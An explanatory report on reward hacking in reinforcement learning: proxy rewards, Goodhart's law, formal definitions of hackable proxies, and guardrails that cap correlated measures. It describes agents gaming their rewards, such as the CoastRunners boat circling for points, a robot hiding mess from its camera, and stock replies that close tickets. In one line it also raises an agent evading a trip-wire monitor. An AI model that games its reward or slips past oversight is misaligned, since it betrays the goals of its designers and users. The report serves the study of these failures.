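# Proxy rewards in reinforcement learning: how they part from the true goal, and how limits on correlated measures can guard against it

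## What is the gap between a reward signal and the goal it stands for?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward, a number it receives after each action. Engineers have used the method to train programs that play video games, control robots and schedule work on computer clusters, and AI companies now use it to train large language models. What the designers want the agent to achieve is called the true objective. In most cases the reward only stands in for that objective, and it is then called a proxy reward. An agent can become very good at collecting a proxy reward without getting any better at the true objective.

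Designers who know this sometimes monitor another quantity as a safeguard. They choose one that usually moves with real performance, such as the length of a queue or the number of complaints, and when it looks bad they restrict the agent or hand control to a simpler rule. Whether this helps depends on how the proxy diverges from the true objective, which takes a little notation to describe exactly.

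### Policies, returns and occupancy

Researchers usually model the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, the agent observes the state s, a description of its current situation, and takes an action a. It then receives a reward R(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state. The new state may be random, but its probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In a boat-racing game, the state might be the positions and speeds of the boats, the action a push on the rudder, and the reward the points the game awards at that step. The agent's policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes this policy.

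The quantity that training tries to raise is the return, a sum of all the rewards in which later ones count for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that an agent with γ = 0 maximises only its next reward, and that it gives later rewards more weight as γ approaches 1. Discounting is also the mathematically simplest way to handle a task with no fixed end. Because returns depend partly on chance, researchers compare policies by their expected return, J(π).

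There is a second way to write J(π), and it makes the gap between proxy and goal much easier to see. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, work with the occupancy measure η, which records how often, with discounting, a policy takes each action in each state:

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · P(sₜ = s and aₜ = a)

This is a list of numbers, one for each pair of state and action. The reward function is a list of the same shape. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the expected return:

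J(π) = η · R

The formula separates what the agent does (η) from how that behaviour is scored (R), so we can score the same policy with both the proxy reward and the true objective. Even if the proxy is badly wrong about some behaviour, it does no harm while η is zero there. The error starts to matter when training moves the policy to that behaviour.

### Why designers settle for a proxy

The simplest reason for the gap is that measuring the true goal can take too much time and effort. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot that cleans an office. The right test of its work might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the office closely for a few hours. Nobody can run that test for every training example, so the designers use quicker ones, such as whether the user looks pleased on walking in or whether any dirt is visible.

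For other goals, the only reward comes at the end of a long task, so the agent has little to learn from until then. Designers often add smaller rewards along the way, which is called reward shaping. These added rewards can change which policy is best unless they have a particular mathematical form (roughly, one in which going round in a circle earns nothing extra) (DeepMind, 2020).

Some goals cannot be measured. The office robot's camera gives it only a partial view, so its designers can base the reward on the messes it sees but not on the messes that exist. Under that reward, the robot can earn as much by blocking its view as by cleaning. A goal like "a helpful answer" has no formula, so designers train a reward model on human judgements instead. Karwowski and colleagues note that the right data can be hard to collect and interpret. A policy trained against the reward model also drifts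 towards behaviour unlike the examples the model learned from, so good accuracy on those examples is little guarantee that the model will score the new behaviour correctly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a language model that produces long explanations because its reward model associates length with quality, and advises developers to log real task metrics separately from the reward.

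Similar causes of the gap between reward and goal, such as a partial view of the goal, turn up across very different tasks. For this reason, Amodei and colleagues thought it unhelpful to blame the gap on careless design. They seem right at least where the reward comes from a reward model, because there is no correct formula that the designer could have overlooked.

The best-known case involved an oversight that was easy to make. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people think the goal of the game is to finish the course quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the race and included the game in an internal benchmark. The agent found an isolated lagoon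 where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing its laps to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

In the notation above, the agent's occupancy was concentrated on a few states in the lagoon, where it earned a high score without making progress in the race. Human play would probably not have exposed the problem because, as Clark and Amodei remark, the vast majority of people would try to finish. Among such players, a high score may well be a fair sign of good racing. The case is only an illustration. It concerns one game with nothing at stake, the designers could have measured finishing directly, and it doesn't show how often such failures happen. Clark and Amodei's explanation does apply to harder tasks, however, because designers frequently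 cannot capture exactly what they want and so end up with "imperfect but easily measured proxies".

### Goodhart's law

Economists faced the same problem forty years earlier. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so many began to guide policy by the money supply instead. Each bank picked the measure of money whose past relationship with national income, and hence with inflation, looked the most stable. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down.

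At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ..." A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings in 1976, lists his paper *Problems of Monetary Management* as the first to refer to "Goodhart's Law". A first-person account that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), and which reads as Goodhart's own encyclopedia entry, describes the line as "humorous, throwaway" and based on limited observation, without deeper analysis. Oil shocks and a property boom and bust would have disturbed the figures anyway, but according to this account, the breakdowns were remarkable because they looked most extreme in the measures that the banks had chosen as targets.

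The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from a later article about audit in British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997). Strathern was drawing on a chapter Keith Hoskin had published the year before, which contained a similar wording.

The 1975 version of Goodhart's law is a better guide to reinforcement learning than the popular one. It concerns a regularity, meaning a relationship between two quantities observed under particular conditions, and pressure changes those conditions. Karwowski and colleagues similarly describe a proxy reward as a measure that correlates with the true objective across some range of policies. Training selects strongly for the proxy and may push the agent outside that range, so that the true objective first improves and then gets worse, a pattern they call Goodharting.

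Amodei and colleagues give the example of a designer who notices that a cleaning robot's success is ordinarily proportional to the amount of bleach it uses, and so rewards it for using bleach. The robot can then earn its reward by pouring bleach down the drain. The designer's observation was correct for robots that used bleach to clean, but it doesn't apply to a robot that pours the bleach away.

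Goodhart's word "tend" also deserves attention. Some proxies survive a good deal of pressure, and the useful question is which ones, and how much.

### The help desk

In this invented numerical example, an agent runs a help desk. Each minute, it resolves a ticket properly, sends a stock reply, or waits. Every minute looks the same to the agent, so there is only one state. The table gives the average result of a minute spent on each action.

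| Action | Closed (proxy reward) | Value to customers (true objective) | Reopened (correlated measure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolve a ticket | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Send a stock reply | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The company trains the agent on tickets closed because its software counts them instantly. It wants the agent's work to be valuable to customers, but measuring that value would mean asking every customer, some time later, whether the problem had gone away. Reopened tickets are a correlated measure. They aren't part of the reward, but the company can count them, and they give some indication of whether the work was good.

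Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 per minute. The weights 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … then add up to 10, so the occupancy measure is three numbers, one per action, that sum to 10. An agent that always resolves tickets has η = (10, 0, 0) and a return of 10 in both tickets closed and value to customers. An agent that always sends stock replies has η = (0, 10, 0) and a return of 15 in tickets closed but only 2 in value. No policy can close more than 1.5 tickets a minute on average, so 15 is the highest possible proxy return. An agent that trains long enough on closed tickets will therefore end up sending only stock replies, which give customers a fifth of the value per minute that resolving tickets would.

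Nothing has malfunctioned here. The agent has found the best policy for the reward it received.

### Three kinds of failure

A learning agent can do harm because its reward is wrong, but also while it explores or when conditions change after training. These problems need different remedies.

When the reward is wrong, harm can persist "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", as Amodei and colleagues put it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with small games on grids of at most ten by ten cells. Each game has a reward function that the agent receives and a performance function, hidden from the agent, that captures what the designers want. In one game, the agent gains 50 points for reaching a goal cell and loses 1 for every step, and a box blocks its way. The agent can take a longer route that pushes the box to the side, where it can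 still be moved back, or a shorter one that pushes the box down to where it can't. The hidden function deducts 5 points for leaving the box stuck against a wall and 10 for leaving it in a corner, but the visible reward does not depend on the box's position.

Leike and colleagues tried two learning algorithms that were recent at the time, A2C and Rainbow. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but both did poorly by the hidden functions in the games where the two differ. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that this was to be expected, because neither algorithm had any mechanism for dealing with a goal missing from its reward. The result is therefore evidence about rewards more than about those two algorithms.

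Exploration can do harm even when the reward is perfect, because an agent learns by trying actions, and some actions are harmful even once. The office robot that puts a wet mop into an electrical socket may receive an accurate penalty, but only after the damage is done. Another of the gridworlds has the agent cross an island to a goal without stepping into the water. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which revisits the suite, describes it as a case where the visible reward equals the safety metric. The only difficulty is staying out of the water while learning.

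A separate problem is that a policy that works in its training environment may fail in a different one, as when a robot behaves on a factory floor the way it learned to in an office. Researchers also study goal misgeneralisation, in which a deployed agent pursues a goal at odds with the one its training encoded. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) treats this separately from reward hacking, in which the agent scores well on the proxy reward but poorly on the true reward.

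The help desk could have any of these problems. An agent trained to maximize closed tickets keeps sending stock replies indefinitely. An agent trained on value itself might still spend its first morning waiting, to learn what effect that has. An agent trained on value during a quiet month might be unable to cope with a product recall.

Amodei and colleagues divide the problems slightly differently. They group exploration with changed conditions, and make a separate class for cases where the designer knows the right objective but cannot practically evaluate it often. But such a designer usually trains on something easier to evaluate, which is a proxy reward like any other.

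Engineers have proposed or built guardrails against all three failures:

- **Exploration.** *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (2022) reports on agents that learn while controlling a live system. Without a safeguard policy to step in, delays could be ten times as long as the worst with one, and in some runs the queues grew so long that the agent never learned at all.
- **Changed conditions.** *A Stackelberg Game Framework with Drainability Guardrails for Pricing and Scaling* (2026) covers an agent that sets prices for shared computing power. It learned under steady demand and then faced a sudden burst in a simulation. Unguarded, it often priced too low and the backlog climbed towards the simulation's ceiling. With a guardrail that enforced a minimum safe price, the backlog stayed bounded and the system recovered.
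- **A wrong reward.** Amodei and colleagues suggest trip wires: the designers leave a loophole open on purpose, watch it, and stop the agent if it goes through. They add that a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trip wire and do its damage less conspicuously.

The idea of guarding an agent through correlated measures also comes from work on exploration and changing workloads. In *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems*, Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2019) let a simple fallback policy take over when an agent that distributes requests among servers lets a queue grow too long. They suggest that engineers of similar systems can base the safety condition on measurements "highly correlated with the performance metric". But the reward in their experiment matched what operators of such a system want, because it penalised the total time that requests spent waiting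 for a response. The agent therefore needed the fallback policy less as it learned.

When the reward is wrong, further training does not fix the problem, because it keeps pushing the agent towards the behaviour the guardrail is meant to stop. The rest of this report is mainly about this harder case.

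## When is a proxy reward safe to optimise?

A help-desk agent could close more tickets and serve customers worse. With the safest kind of proxy, no change of policy could raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that almost no such proxies exist for an agent that can choose its actions with any probabilities. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) require only that the proxy correlate with the true objective under some familiar policy. Many proxies meet this much weaker condition, but optimising them can still do harm.

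### Unhackable proxies

Skalse and colleagues compare policies in pairs. A proxy is hackable if the policies under consideration include two, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) but J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

A proxy is hackable if moving from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If there is no such pair of policies, the proxy is unhackable. The definition does not depend on the path training takes. Skalse and colleagues chose this because deep reinforcement learning often settles on a policy far from the best, and further training can then suddenly change the agent's behaviour.

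The paper's example is a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one.

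A proxy that ignores differences in importance can also be hackable, depending on how large those differences are. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives a reward of 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom earns twice the reward of cleaning the kitchen but is worth only 2.5. Roughly, a designer can leave out details as long as their combined importance is less than that of any single detail that stays in.

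An unhackable proxy doesn't guarantee a good result. Increasing the proxy return never lowers the true return, but two policies with the same proxy return can have different true returns. For example, a robot that gets no reward for cleaning the kitchen may well leave it dirty, since its proxy return is the same either way.

### Why mixing actions leaves so few

The robot has only eight policies, one for each combination of rooms. Most reinforcement learning agents choose their actions with probabilities, which can take any value from 0 to 1, so they have infinitely many policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all of these policies, a proxy for any meaningful objective is unhackable only if it is trivial or equivalent to the true objective. A trivial proxy gives every policy the same return, so the agent has nothing to learn from. An equivalent proxy ranks all policies in the same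 order as the true objective. A designer could make one by multiplying the true reward by a positive number, adding a constant to it, or adding shaping rewards of the harmless form mentioned earlier, but all of these methods require the true reward, which the designer doesn't have.

The reason is that the return, J(π) = η · R, is a linear function of the occupancy measure. At the help desk, every policy is a point in a triangle. The corners are the policies that always resolve tickets, always send stock replies or always wait, and the other points are mixtures. Because the return is linear, all policies that close the same number of tickets lie on a straight line across the triangle, and the lines for different numbers are parallel. Policies of equal value to customers form another set of parallel lines.

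If the two sets of lines run in different directions, they cross. The two lines through any point inside the triangle divide the area around that point into four wedges. Both returns rise in one wedge and both fall in the opposite one. In the other two, one return rises while the other falls, and the width of these wedges depends on the angle between the two rewards. The policies at the start and end of a small step into either of these two wedges form a pair that makes the proxy hackable.

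For example, an agent that spends a third of its time on each action could shift one percentage point from resolving tickets to sending stock replies. It would close 0.005 more tickets a minute and deliver 0.008 less value. Such steps are impossible only if the two sets of lines are parallel and both returns rise in the same direction. All policies then rank in the same order under both rewards.

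The full proof extends this picture to any MDP with finitely many states and actions. With |S| states and |A| actions, the occupancy measures fill a region of |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions. For one state and three actions that gives two, the dimensions of the triangle. The proof has three steps:

1. Take any two policies with the same true return. They may lie at the edge of the region, where some steps are impossible. So make a small copy of the pair in the interior, where a step in any direction leads to the occupancy measure of another real policy.
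2. In more dimensions, the lines of equal return become flat surfaces. If the proxy's surface through one of the copied points differs from the true objective's, some nearby policy has a higher proxy return and a lower true return, and the proxy is hackable. For an unhackable proxy the surfaces must therefore coincide, so the two copied points have the same proxy return as well.
3. Because the return is linear, copying the pair at a smaller scale preserves ties. The original two policies must therefore also tie on the proxy.

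The same argument works with the two rewards swapped, so they tie on exactly the same pairs of policies. Since neither can reverse the other's order, they must rank every pair the same way.

The proof requires only a region of policies, however small, in which the agent can adjust its action probabilities in every direction. It therefore doesn't help to consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies that pick one action almost every time, because both sets contain such a region. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which is mainly about agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment, reaches the same result by comparing the gradients of the true and proxy returns, which are the directions in which each return increases fastest. Unless the gradients point in the same direction at every policy, some small change to the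 policy raises one return and lowers the other.

This also limits what a guardrail can achieve. A cap on reopened tickets rules out some policies, but it usually leaves a region where the agent can still adjust its behaviour in every direction, and the proxy is as hackable there as before. The cap may still be worth having if it excludes the most damaging policies.

Skalse and colleagues mention constrained reinforcement learning, which builds such limits into training, as a possible alternative to relying on a reward alone. Laidlaw and colleagues object that this only replaces the problem of designing a reward with the problem of specifying constraints. Their objection is partly fair, but a limit on one measure can be much easier to write down than a complete reward.

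### Choosing from a finite list

More proxies qualify if the agent has to choose from a finite list of policies, such as all those that never randomise. Skalse and colleagues proved that such a list always has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true objective. Gradually changing the true reward into its exact opposite produces one, because two policies must tie before they swap places. At the first such tie, the reward ranks some policies equally that the true reward ranked differently, but it has not yet reversed the order of any pair.

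In the help desk example, suppose we raise the true value of a stock reply until it equals that of resolving a ticket. The resulting proxy gives 1 for either action and 0 for waiting. It is unhackable if the agent must always take the same action, but hackable if the agent can mix actions. Sending only stock replies scores 1.0 a minute on the proxy but has a true value of 0.2, while resolving tickets nine minutes in ten and waiting for the tenth scores 0.9 and has a true value of 0.9.

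*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes a small correction to the theorem as first published, requiring that the occupancy measures of the listed policies not all lie on one line. Two policies are therefore too few. If the only options were resolving every ticket and sending only stock replies, a reward that favoured the better policy would be equivalent to the true reward, one that favoured the worse would be hackable, and one that treated them alike would be trivial.

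The theorem about finite lists of policies might help a company that compares a handful of finished policies, but it does not help when training gradually adjusts an agent's action probabilities.

### What the strict definition leaves out

Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as "arguably too strict". A proxy counts as hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, however small the loss and however unlikely the agent is to find those two policies. The pair might even include a policy that does extremely well on the true reward but badly on the proxy. As an example of how unlikely such a policy can be, they remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way.

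Skalse and colleagues worry more about simple behaviours with a low proxy return and a high true return. An agent may pass through these early in training, when they would lead its designers to trust a proxy that later produces bad results. They suggest that later work could ignore reversals below a chosen size, or weight them by how likely training is to produce them. They also stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

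Nearly every proxy anyone would use is hackable in this sense, so the label does little to separate good proxies from bad ones. Skalse and colleagues conclude that rewards learned from human judgements are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

### Proxies that track the goal under a reference policy

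Laidlaw and colleagues use a reference policy to define reward hacking. Their definition distinguishes reasonable proxies from rewards that were never any good, such as the negative of the true reward. An agent trained on that will do badly, but hardly anyone would call it hacking a proxy. The definition also specifies how bad a result has to be, since a mediocre outcome isn't necessarily reward hacking.

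A reward qualifies as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits:

r = E_ref[ (R_proxy − m_proxy)/σ_proxy × (R_true − m_true)/σ_true ] > 0

E_ref is the average over state-action pairs, weighted by the reference policy's occupancy measure. The m and σ terms are the means and standard deviations of the rewards under that policy, so r is the ordinary correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. The proxy is hackable if this happens for a policy with the highest possible proxy return.

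One example is a traffic simulator in which a few automated cars share the road with human drivers. The true objective is to keep total commute time low, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, faster traffic usually means shorter commutes. But an agent that optimises average speed learns to block the highway on-ramps. Cars already on the highway then move freely, which raises the average speed, while cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

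Average speed is hackable under the strict definition too, but so is almost any other proxy for commute time. A sensible designer might have chosen average speed because it correlates with commute time, but optimising it gave worse results than the reference policy, which here imitates human driving.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five settings: traffic, lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic, insulin doses for simulated patients, a language model trained against a reward model, and a gridworld about watering tomatoes. For the language model, a larger reward model stood in for the true objective. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the reference policy, and optimising it without restraint brought the true return below that policy's. The settings came largely from earlier work on reward hacking, so the test shows that the definition fits recognised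 cases but gives little evidence about how many correlated proxies would be harmless.

The two definitions can disagree. Suppose a stock reply were worth 0.6 to customers instead of 0.2. Resolving tickets would still be better, so the number of tickets closed would still be hackable in the strict sense. But sending only stock replies would now be better than choosing among the three actions at random, which would deliver 0.53 a minute. With random choice as the reference policy, Laidlaw and colleagues' definition would not count sending only stock replies as reward hacking.

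### What the reference policy has to supply

In the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw says the reference policy represents the behaviour behind the reward function. This may be the behaviour a designer had in mind when writing the reward, or the behaviour in the data used to train a reward model. The definition therefore assumes that somebody can specify that behaviour. It also assumes that the behaviour earns varying rewards, because the correlation is undefined for a policy that earns the same reward at every step and so has a standard deviation of zero.

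Even then, designers rarely know r exactly, since calculating it requires the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, note that designers often derive proxies from rules of thumb or from noisy, limited data, which leaves r uncertain. They also point out that r does not constrain the true reward in states and actions that the reference policy never visits. The true reward there could be arbitrarily bad without changing r. For the same reason, the guarantee that Laidlaw and colleagues derive from their definition covers only policies that stay within the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Their guarantee uses a chi-squared penalty for straying from the reference policy.

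The reference policy also does not have to be good. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) deliberately use a suboptimal one, which might come from simple rules or a system already in use. People compare its behaviour with that of an agent trained on the proxy, and their answers are used to correct the proxy. A weak reference policy can be useful for this comparison, but it is an easy threshold to pass when testing for reward hacking, because an agent can do better than it and still perform poorly.

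### The help desk under both definitions

The number of tickets closed is a hackable proxy in the strict sense, because always sending stock replies closes more tickets than always resolving the customer's problem, but helps customers less.

To calculate the correlation, suppose the reference policy chooses each action a third of the time. On average, it closes 0.83 tickets a minute and its work is worth 0.40 a minute to customers. The table shows how far each action is from these averages.

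| Action | Tickets closed, relative to average | Value, relative to average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolve a ticket | +0.17 | +0.60 | +0.10 |
| Send a stock reply | +0.67 | −0.20 | −0.13 |
| Wait | −0.83 | −0.40 | +0.33 |

The products average 0.10. Dividing that by the two standard deviations, 0.624 and 0.432, gives a correlation of about 0.37, which is positive, so tickets closed qualifies as a proxy. The policy that closes the most tickets sends only stock replies and is worth 0.20 a minute, half as much as choosing at random, so the proxy is hackable under this definition as well.

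The rewards in this example are fixed, but the correlation between them depends on the reference policy:

| Reference policy | Correlation | Value per minute under it | Is tickets closed a hackable proxy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action a third of the time | 0.37 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Half resolving, half waiting | 1.00 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Half resolving, half stock replies | −1.00 | 0.60 | No, it isn't a proxy at all |
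| 10% resolving, 10% stock replies, 80% waiting | 0.65 | 0.12 | No, the optimised agent does better |

An agent rewarded for closing tickets learns the same policy in every row. A company whose staff had only resolved tickets or waited would see a perfect correlation between closed and resolved tickets, and no warning about stock replies, because nobody had sent one.

The correlation between two rewards depends on the distribution of behaviour, and optimisation changes that distribution. When the agent chooses at random, the correlation is positive mainly because waiting closes no tickets and helps no customers. Training on closed tickets discourages waiting more than any other action. Suppose that partway through training the agent spends 30 percent of its time resolving tickets, 60 percent sending stock replies and 10 percent waiting. Its work is worth 0.42 a minute, slightly more than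 under random choice, but the correlation under this new behaviour has already fallen to −0.14.

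## Why does a correlated proxy stop helping and start hurting?

An agent rewarded for closing tickets helps customers at first, but ends up sending only stock replies. We can find the point where the benefit turns into harm by raising the optimisation pressure gradually. Suppose the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × proxy reward). At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it increasingly favours the actions that close the most tickets. Karwowski and colleagues use a similar rule as one of two measures of optimisation pressure, but theirs also counts the future rewards an action leads to.

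| β | Waiting | Resolving | Stock replies | Tickets closed per minute | Value per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.83 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 21% | 35% | 44% | 1.01 | 0.435 |
| 1 | 12% | 33% | 55% | 1.15 | 0.441 |
| 2 | 4% | 26% | 71% | 1.32 | 0.401 |
| 4 | 0.2% | 12% | 88% | 1.44 | 0.295 |
| No limit | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.50 | 0.200 |

Up to about β = 1, the extra stock replies almost entirely replace waiting. Customers gain because a minute of stock replies is worth 0.2 to them, while a minute of waiting is worth nothing. Beyond that point, little waiting is left to replace, so stock replies increasingly take time away from resolving tickets, and customers lose 0.8 for each minute shifted.

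The turning point has an exact description. A small increase in β makes actions with an above-average proxy reward more likely and the others less likely, in proportion to their distance from the average. The true value therefore changes at a rate equal to the covariance of the two rewards under the agent's current policy:

d E[true] / dβ = Cov(proxy, true)

Covariance has the same sign as correlation. In this example, both start positive and reach zero at β ≈ 0.86, where the value peaks at 0.442 a minute. So the correlation that matters is the one under the agent's current behaviour. The number of closed tickets keeps rising throughout, so someone watching only that proxy would not notice when the value starts to fall.

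Researchers have proposed three more general explanations of this pattern. They differ in how bad they allow the result to be.

### Resources drained from whatever the proxy omits

The help-desk agent has limited time, and its reward leaves out whether customers' problems went away. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this combination in general. In their model, a robot changes the world on a person's behalf. A state of the world, s, is a list of attributes, and the person's utility U(s) rises with each attribute. The person can describe only some of the attributes to the robot, so the robot's proxy utility rises with those and does not depend on the rest. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, represents scarcity. Because C also rises with each attribute, a robot that has reached the limit can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

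The first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy has fallen to its lowest possible value. Suppose one were still above its minimum. The robot could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and score higher, so it would not have settled.

That need not be bad for the person, since the minimum may be tolerable and the resources may do more good elsewhere. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and U is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the sum of the four attributes' squares is capped at 100 in the model. The designers reward only revenue and engagement.

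For example, suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1, diversity and well-being each start at 7, and none of them can fall below zero.

| | Revenue, engagement (each) | Diversity, well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system reaches the best possible state midway, but optimizing the proxy further leaves it in a worse state than the one it started in. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran the example themselves, utility also rose, levelled off and fell. The loss occurred whichever pair of attributes they included in the proxy.

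They explain the turn with a quantity called sensitivity, the extra utility that an attribute yields per unit of resource spent on it:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

In the example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and 0.07 for diversity, so shifting resources to revenue gains much more utility than it loses. At the midpoint all four sensitivities are 0.1, and each further shift loses more than it gains. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the proxy contains the attributes with the highest sensitivities and the robot wastes nothing, any improvement in the proxy close to the starting state also improves true utility. This guarantee stops holding as the favoured attributes become plentiful.

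Their main theorem shows that optimising an incomplete proxy will eventually push the person's utility to or below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold. The first is that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the feasible states with at least a given utility form a compact set.) The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem holds for any optimisation algorithm, so a gentler or cleverer robot would still eventually push utility that low.

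This result depends on the assumption that every attribute competes for the same resources. If preserving an omitted attribute takes no resources, the robot gains nothing by reducing it. The possible harm also depends on whether an attribute has a floor. At the help desk, a minute's work is never worth less than zero, so the harm is limited. The theorem is more worrying for things that have no natural floor, such as debts or pollution.

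It also suggests why a guardrail might help. If the robot has to leave all the omitted attributes as they were, and the proxy scores the remaining ones correctly, any gain in the proxy is a gain in utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider this requirement hard to enforce when the set of attributes is large and unknown. A cap on reopened tickets is a simpler attempt at the same thing, but it covers only one omitted attribute, and does so indirectly.

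### Bends at the edge of the policy space

A very abstract constraint limits what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot can do to the world. In an MDP, the constraint is the set of possible policies, and Karwowski and colleagues use the shape of this set to explain Goodharting. The occupancy measures of all policies form a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces and no dents. The help desk's triangle is a simple example. Each reward corresponds to a direction in this solid, and a policy's return increases as its occupancy measure moves in that direction.

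Some parts of a reward, such as a constant added for every action, don't affect how it ranks policies. Karwowski and colleagues remove these parts by projecting the proxy and true rewards onto the directions in which policies can move, then measure the angle between the projections. The two rewards rank all policies identically when this angle is 0 degrees and in opposite orders when it is 180 degrees.

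In the help desk example, projecting a reward means subtracting its average over the three actions. Because there is only one state, the cosine of the angle between the projected proxy and true rewards equals their correlation under random choice, 0.37, so the angle is about 68 degrees.

Suppose training follows the path of steepest ascent, always moving in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. Inside the polytope, that direction is the projected proxy reward. If the angle is below 90 degrees, each step also moves partly along the true reward, so the true return must rise at first. When the path reaches a face of the polytope, it has to turn and follow the face in whichever direction there raises the proxy return fastest, which may point away from the true reward.

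The help-desk agent starts at the centre of the triangle. Along the straight part of the path, waiting falls quickly, stock replies rise quickly and resolving rises a little. Waiting runs out when the agent spends 40 percent of its time resolving and 60 percent on stock replies, at a value of 0.52 a minute. The path has now met the edge of the triangle on which the agent never waits. The only way to close more tickets is to slide along that edge towards stock replies, and the value falls steadily to 0.20. (The exponential rule peaked lower, at 0.44, because it starts to displace resolved tickets before it has got rid of waiting.)

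Karwowski and colleagues show that hitting a face can make the true return fall only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the line perpendicular to the face. At the help desk those angles are 68 and 19 degrees, so the condition is easily met. A proxy closer to the true objective is less likely to meet it.

They also prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path. In the help desk example, it drops from 1.08 on the straight part to 0.35 along the edge. Each new direction is at least as far from the proxy's direction as the previous one, so the risk of turning against the true reward tends to grow as training continues. These bends can be detected from the proxy return alone, so they can also serve as a signal for stopping early.

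The claim that real training behaves like steepest ascent is only an expectation, based on steepest ascent's similarity to gradient methods. Also, a small angle between the proxy and the true reward does not rule out a large loss, because the angle pools the errors over all states and actions. In a problem with many thousands of states, a proxy can be badly wrong about a handful and still lie at a small angle to the true reward, yet a policy may be able to spend nearly all its time in that handful, somewhat as the boat in the lagoon did.

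The harm is bounded when there are finitely many states and actions, because the polytope is then bounded and so is the true return over it. At worst, training can take the agent from the best policy to the worst one.

### Selecting for the proxy's errors

We can also treat the proxy as the true objective plus an error. If the proxy return is within ε of the true return for every policy, then the policy with the highest proxy return has a true return within 2ε of the best possible, so optimisation can do little damage when ε is small. Serious harm requires that the error be large for some policies and that the optimiser find one of them.

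Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways a correlated proxy can stop helping and start hurting, and they expect these to often occur together. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy contains noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for favourable noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best.

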